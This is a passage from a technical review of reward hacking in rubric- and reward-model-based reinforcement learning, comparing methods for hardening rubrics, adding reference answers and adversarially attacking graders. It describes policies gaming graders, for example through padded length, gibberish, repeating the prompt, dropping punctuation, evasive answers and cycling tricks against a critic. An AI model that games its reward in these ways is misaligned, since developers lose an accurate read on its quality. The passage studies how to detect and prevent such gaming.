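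Skipping the diagnosis also leaves the faulty criterion in the rubric, and the developer doesn't learn which one it is. A misordered pair can also stay misordered. In the four-criterion example, the worse answer gained 2 points on each of two criteria and lost 3 on the emergency advice. If each criterion had an even chance of being dropped, ignoring the minimum of three, the worse answer would still win on half the steps, lose on three eighths and tie on one eighth.

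Random dropping is also as likely to remove a safety requirement as a formatting rule, so on some steps the reward doesn't penalize dangerous omissions. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting criteria that must always count, but doesn't test this. Dropping too many criteria also hurts performance. At a dropout rate of 60%, the 8B medical model scored half a point lower than without dropout.

POW3R raises the weights of criteria on which the rollouts differ. In the same medical setting, a simplified version scored 27.0, lower than ordinary training, and had the highest overclaim fraction of any 8B medical run, at 42.2%. This is one run and the difference is small, but it fits the concern that such weights can favour a trick while it spreads.

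### Attacking the rubric before training

Rewriting a rubric can remove the fault itself, provided that someone finds it first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faults by having language models try to cheat the rubric before any policy trains on it. Each round of the method, RubricArmor, has four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
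2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if it gets full marks, and a separate quality judge must then confirm that the defect is present and substantially lowers quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands if the attack now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new wording catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

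In one case, the answer named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check on location. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The repaired rubrics ordered 77.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

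Training on repaired rather than single-pass rubrics also produced better policies. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.2% to 24.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 41.7% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues take these gains as indirect evidence that the policies gamed the rubrics less, though they didn't measure false credit during training.

The attacker, the quality judge, the repair model and the reviewer all ran on the same language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If that model is wrong about a drug, it may revise a rubric so that correct answers lose points. Accepting a revision doesn't require grading a good answer, so the reviewer is the only safeguard against a criterion that is too strict. A trusted reference answer would allow a simple extra check that the revision lowers the attack's score without lowering the reference's.

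### Criteria that silence can satisfy

*Rubricon* also writes rubrics automatically, but checks the criteria against sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It subtracts the weak model's pass rate on each criterion from the strong model's. If the strong model passes 20% of the time and the weak model 60%, the difference is −0.40 and the criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. *Rubricon* removes any criterion with a difference below −0.10.

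It also removes criteria if a language model judges that an evasive or weak answer could pass them. In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. A draft criterion required the answer not to reassure the user that home treatment is safe. An answer with no useful content meets this criterion, so *Rubricon* deleted it, along with several similar prohibitions. For this question, the rank correlation between the generated rubric's scores and those from a physicians' rubric rose from 0.42 to 0.93 after pruning. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation rose much less after pruning in the first round, from 0.395 to 0.408.

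Deleting a criterion that prohibits a statement is riskier in training than in evaluation. The criterion may not help rank eight answers that all tell the user to call an ambulance, but it would penalise a policy that later began to offer false reassurance. A developer could instead turn it into a fault criterion that only subtracts points, so that an answer gains nothing for avoiding a dangerous statement but still loses points for making one. Under GRPO, this change has to come with a positive criterion for the right advice, because changing the sign alone shifts every rollout's score equally and leaves the advantages the same.

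A criterion can also be so narrow that a good answer fails because it takes a different approach. In one *Rubricon* experiment, a language model compared sample answers with an expert's answer and turned the flaws it listed into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices. *Rubricon*'s final method only instructs the model to avoid criteria tied to one approach. Several independent expert answers would make it possible to test for narrow criteria. If two experts solve a problem in different but acceptable ways, a criterion that either answer fails needs broader wording.

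*Rubricon* compared its rubrics with those from the strongest competing generator by using each set to train a Qwen3.5-9B policy. After eight passes through 1,204 HealthBench questions, the policy trained with *Rubricon*'s rubrics scored 0.739 on held-out questions under physician-written rubrics, compared with 0.708 for the policy trained with the competitor's. The advantage was also about 0.03 under two other judges. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much removing weak criteria contributed.

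### Revising the rubric during training

No test before training can cover everything a policy will try. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) keeps a record of the policy's behaviour and uses it to revise the rubric throughout training.

A language model writes a report on each rollout. The report lists any signs of reward hacking, with the evidence and a confidence level, and explains how the current criteria or weights may have encouraged the behaviour. It also covers whether the policy is doing as well as expected at this stage and what the policy should learn next. A summary of each step identifies the main hacking risk, the weakest criterion and any criteria that have become too easy.

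Before each revision, another model reads the last four summaries and searches the older records for similar problems. It can then create, reword, delete, merge or split criteria, or change their weights. It logs the edits, the history it consulted and the lessons for later steps. The log helps the model avoid repeating failed repairs.

With one rubric shared by all questions, AMARIS scored 41.1% on GPQA-Diamond and 35.6 on HealthBench, compared with 38.8% and 33.0 for the best alternatives. Without the stored history, it scored 39.2% and 33.8. Most of the improvement remained when Wu and colleagues trained a new policy with the final rubric fixed throughout; that policy scored 40.9% and 35.5. MetaRubric's final rubric did poorly in a similar test, so the benefit of revising a rubric during training, as opposed to finding a better one, seems to vary between methods.

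These scores don't measure whether the hacking reports were accurate. Wu and colleagues didn't check the reports against a second judge's verdicts or against gaming they had planted themselves, which CHERRL would allow. By default, GPT-OSS-120B both scored the rollouts and wrote the reports, so it had to find its own scoring mistakes. Wang and colleagues' regrading showed that this can work to some extent, but it will miss errors that the model makes in both roles.

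Changing the rubric during training makes the reward curve hard to interpret. If the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after a revision, the policy may have become worse or the rubric may have become stricter. A developer should grade saved answers from the whole run with one fixed rubric and judge, separate from those used for training.

### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What it changes | What the developer has to trust |
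|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | How often each criterion counts | The rubric as a whole |
| ProRubric | How verdicts combine | A model's decision about which criteria belong together |
| RubricArmor | Wording and coverage, before training | A model's ability to recognise a serious defect |
| *Rubricon* | Which criteria the rubric contains | That the stronger model's answers are usually better |
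| AMARIS | Criteria and weights, during training | A model's diagnosis of the rollouts |

None of these methods requires reference answers, though *Rubricon* can use expert answers when it writes criteria, and AMARIS can give correct answers, where they exist, to the model that writes the reports. This makes the methods practical for thousands of questions that no expert has answered. But without reference answers, most of them depend on a language model's judgement, and that model may share the training judge's errors.

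A developer with trusted answers to even 100 questions can check the result of any of these methods. The developer grades the policy's answers and the reference answers under the old and new rewards, then counts the misordered pairs under each. Dropout leaves the rubric unchanged, so the developer has to compare policies trained with and without it. If a good reference answer loses points after a rewrite, the criteria it fails show where the new wording may be too strict.

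## Putting the reference answer inside the reward

Developers can also put the comparison with a reference answer into the reward, so that the policy earns points for beating the reference. The trusted reference answers then influence every training update. But this also directly trains the policy to do well on the comparison that would otherwise expose gaming.

### Rewarding the lead over a reference

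The simplest version subtracts the reference answer's score from the policy's. Under GRPO this changes nothing, because it lowers every rollout's score by the same amount.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference through a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where the two scores are equal. With $M$ references, the reward is

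$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\bigl(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the policy's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ its score for reference $m$. Each term is the reward model's implied probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to that reference.

Suppose the reference answer scores 2 and four rollouts score 0, 1, 3 and 10, with the 10 due to a trick. The table shows each rollout's GRPO advantage under three rewards.

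| Score | Raw score, or score minus reference | Sigmoid of the difference | 1 for beating the reference, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −1.16 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.74 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 10 (trick) | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1 |

The raw score discourages the third rollout, even though that rollout beats the reference, because the trick raises the group's mean. The other two rewards reinforce the third rollout and shrink the trick's advantage, but they still reinforce the trick because the score includes the grader's mistake.

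The sigmoid's protection also weakens as the trick spreads. If half the rollouts outscore the reference by 7 points and half by 8, their rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this difference into advantages of −1 and 1. A win-or-loss reward would be the same for every rollout, so it would stop reinforcing the trick.

### The same reward model with and without a reference

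Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *Echo-N1* while building a chatbot for emotional companionship. In one setup, the policy received the raw score from the reward model WorldPM-72B, with no reference. In the other, it received WorldPM's estimate of the probability that its answer was better than a fixed reference, a highly rated answer from the data used to fine-tune WorldPM.

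Gaming began after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it. Zhang and colleagues judged the onset from the training curves, by a rapid rise in reward and a sudden increase in answer length, and didn't check it with a second judge or human ratings. Their diagnosis is plausible, since in other WorldPM runs the policy had learned to write answers of the maximum length regardless of quality. The reference delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it, and the delay may be partly due to chance, since they mention no repeat runs of the comparison.

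The reward with a reference also differed from the raw score in range, because it was a probability between 0 and 1 and the raw score was unbounded. If WorldPM's probability came from the difference between two scores, as is usual for this kind of model, the bounds may explain the whole delay. Mapping the raw score to the same range without a reference would test this. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the probability with a plain win or loss delayed gaming further, which suggests that the shape of the reward matters.

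The reference also couldn't correct WorldPM's tendency to give length too much weight. The preferred answers in WorldPM's fine-tuning data were usually longer than the rejected ones. A long reference is harder to beat, but the policy can still beat it by writing even more.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with their own judge, which reasons in words before comparing the policy's answer with the reference. With this judge, the reward rose steadily, without a spike. WorldPM had been more accurate on a fixed test set, scoring 98.0% against the judge's 93.3%, so accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to performance in training, as it was for Xie and colleagues' probes. However, Zhang and colleagues combined the judge with a second reward, for sounding human, which may have contributed to the stability.

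### A critic that learns to recognise the expert

WorldPM stayed fixed while the policy learned to exploit it. In RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, the grader learns along with the policy. One language model both answers the questions and acts as the critic that tries to pick the expert's answer from each pair.

In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. The policy received a reward of 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.

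Ties matter more as the policy approaches the expert. If the policy's answers are as good as the expert's and look the same, a critic that has to choose can only guess. About half the rollouts then earn 1 and the rest earn 0 by luck, and training reinforces the lucky ones. If the critic can declare a tie, it earns 0.55 for doing so and an average of 0.5 for guessing, so it does best to choose only when it is more than 55% confident. If it declares a tie for every rollout, the rollouts all earn 0.6 and the policy stays as it is.

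Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems, from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.9 points, so the drop supports the argument only weakly.

The critic settled on declaring ties about 70% of the time, which seems high for a policy that answered only 41.3% of the test problems correctly. If accuracy during training was similar, the critic must have declared ties on at least about half of the wrong answers, even if it did so on every correct one. Each of those wrong answers would have earned 0.6. The critic probably couldn't tell which answer was right without solving the problem, and it was the same small model as the policy.

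RARO still beat every other method that learned from the same expert answers. The table gives accuracy for the first four rows and, for poetry, the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to a published one. The Countdown task is to write an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.

| Task and policy size | RARO | Best other method using expert answers | Rewarded by an exact checker |
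|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 41.3% | 37.7% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 49.1% | 43.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 25.0% | 5.9% | – |

The policy also gamed the critic. When Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on recent answers, it stopped detecting old tricks, and the policy cycled through a fixed set of patterns that exploited it. The critic's reward began to swing after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie. To prevent this, they draw half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers. Reddy M and Karmakar needed new test results to refit their reward model, but RARO needs no new labels because the developer always knows which answer the expert wrote.

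This doesn't help a developer much with diagnosis. A developer can inspect a rubric's criteria and weights, but the critic's preferences are hard to summarise and can change greatly during training. In the poetry runs, the policy's and critic's rewards both fluctuated, as did the score on held-out prompts, though that score trended upward overall.

### Searching for bad answers that beat a baseline

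The reference answer doesn't have to come from an expert. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Its method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write much worse answers that the reward model still scores higher. The premise of the misordering argument holds even if the reference answer is mediocre, because the attacker's answer is so poor.

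For a prompt $x$, let $T(x)$ be the average score that the target reward model $R_1$ gives the starting model's answers. The attacker also gets a score from a second reward model, $R_2$, and its reward for an answer $y$ is

$$\begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ gives any answer below the baseline a lower reward than any answer above it. With $\lambda$ around 10, a very low score from the second model adds much more to the attacker's reward than a very high score from the target. For example, an answer that the target scores 1 and the second model scores −2 gets a reward of 21, while an answer they score 3 and 0 gets only 3.

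Adv-RM treats an answer as bad if it beats the baseline and its $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is far above the usual range for the starting model's answers. It infers that the answer is bad from disagreement between two reward models, which works only in extreme cases. When Bukharin and colleagues measured quality with a larger reward model, the correlation between quality and disagreement was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's.

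They also attacked three large reward models and checked whether other judges agreed that the attacker's answers were worse. Four human annotators rated 50 samples for each attack method.

| Attacked reward model | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For two of the three, the humans left about a fifth of the attacks unconfirmed. A developer who adds every attack to the training data as a bad example will teach the reward model some wrong rankings.

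Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Few attacks worked on more than one model, so a list of attacks found on one grader may be little help with another.

Bukharin and colleagues used smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, for the retraining experiments. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data. In each pair, the preferred answer was an above-average one from the starting model and the rejected answer was an attack. They then retrained the reward model from the beginning. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

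Policies trained with the repaired reward model improved on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting with three random seeds, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. The repair barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, raising it from 83.3% to 84.0%. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

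If both reward models overrate the same answer, the attacker is not rewarded for writing it. In the simulated setting, the two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. A developer could use Adv-RM to find many candidate answers and have people confirm which are bad before retraining.

### Strong answers as a source of criteria

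Developers who want to keep a rubric can compare answers to write new criteria for it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this during training, to catch faults that rubrics written in advance tend to miss. In its example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an accurate but needless remark about how the product dissolves in acid. Both get full marks, and only comparing them reveals what the rubric is missing.

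In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why the best answers are the most useful to compare. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model favours answers in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The original top-scoring tenth then supplies about 15% of the trained policy's answers when $\beta = 1$, and 63% when $\beta = 0.1$. Scoring errors near the top therefore matter much more as training goes further.

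They conclude that a grader can guide training well even if it ranks only the best answers correctly. But they assume that the grader gives equally good answers the same score. A trick breaks that assumption by earning a poor answer a top score while other answers of the same quality still score low. Comparing strong answers helps a grader tell excellent from good, but a developer still needs a method like Adv-RM to find bad answers that score near the top.

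GPT-4.1 refines a rubric by comparing two answers and turning their differences into new or revised criteria. In the repeated version, the current rubric scores a pool of answers each round, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two. For one patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

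*Chasing the Tail* used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The win rate below is the share of 1,000 medical questions on which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Source of the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
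| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

In longer runs, the win rate began to collapse after about 60 steps with the original rubrics and about 160 with the last kind in the table. The rubrics' accuracy at ordering pairs of strong answers also rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. This improvement doesn't fully explain the better policies, because the rubrics from four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs reached 49.2% but trained a slightly worse policy.

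GPT-4.1's choice of what to reward determined whether the strong answers counted as correct and which of the two counted as better, so nobody had to establish either separately. The win rates also rest on GPT-4.1's judgments. HealthBench is a somewhat more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria.

### What the reference can no longer do

Once the reward depends on beating a reference, a rising win rate is weak evidence of better quality, because real improvement and gaming both raise it. Testing against references held back from training doesn't distinguish the two if the same grader makes the comparison, since a trick that beats the training references will probably beat the held-back ones too. The developer still needs blinded raters, or hidden correct answers like those Cai and colleagues used for mathematics.

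The source of the references also matters for the final test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers for *Echo-N1*'s empathy training and also judged the simulated conversations used to test it. The trained model succeeded in 14 of 30 conversations, and the original model in none. Some of that gain could reflect Gemini's bias toward certain kinds of sympathetic reply.

RARO carries a further risk because its critic earns points for recognising the expert's answer, even when the other answer is better. The bicarbonate reference leaves out two blood values that its rubric requires. A policy that included them would write a more complete answer, but the critic could learn that answers with those values never come from the expert. Training would then teach the policy to leave them out. An audit could have revealed that the reference was wrong to omit them.

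Even so, RARO can teach a policy to do more than copy. On Countdown, its policy learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, while a policy trained directly to reproduce the expert solutions did not. But the experiments don't show what happens when a policy is better than its expert. The expert answers in Countdown and DeepMath were correct, so resembling them did little harm, and the poetry policy lost to the published poem three times out of four.

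A win-or-loss reward can also keep the policy near the reference's level. If each of 16 rollouts has a 95% chance of beating the reference, all 16 win on 44% of questions, and those questions provide no training signal. At a 99% chance, this rises to 85% of questions. A reference that is far too strong also removes the signal, because every rollout loses. *Echo-N1* therefore used middling references, rated 3 out of 5, and dropped questions on which the policy already won reliably. Those questions are worth reading before they are dropped, because the policy can also win reliably by exploiting the grader.

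Training works best with references that the policy beats about half the time, but an audit requires references at least as good as the policy's answers. A developer could collect two references for each question, using a middling one in the reward and showing one written by an expert only to the auditors.
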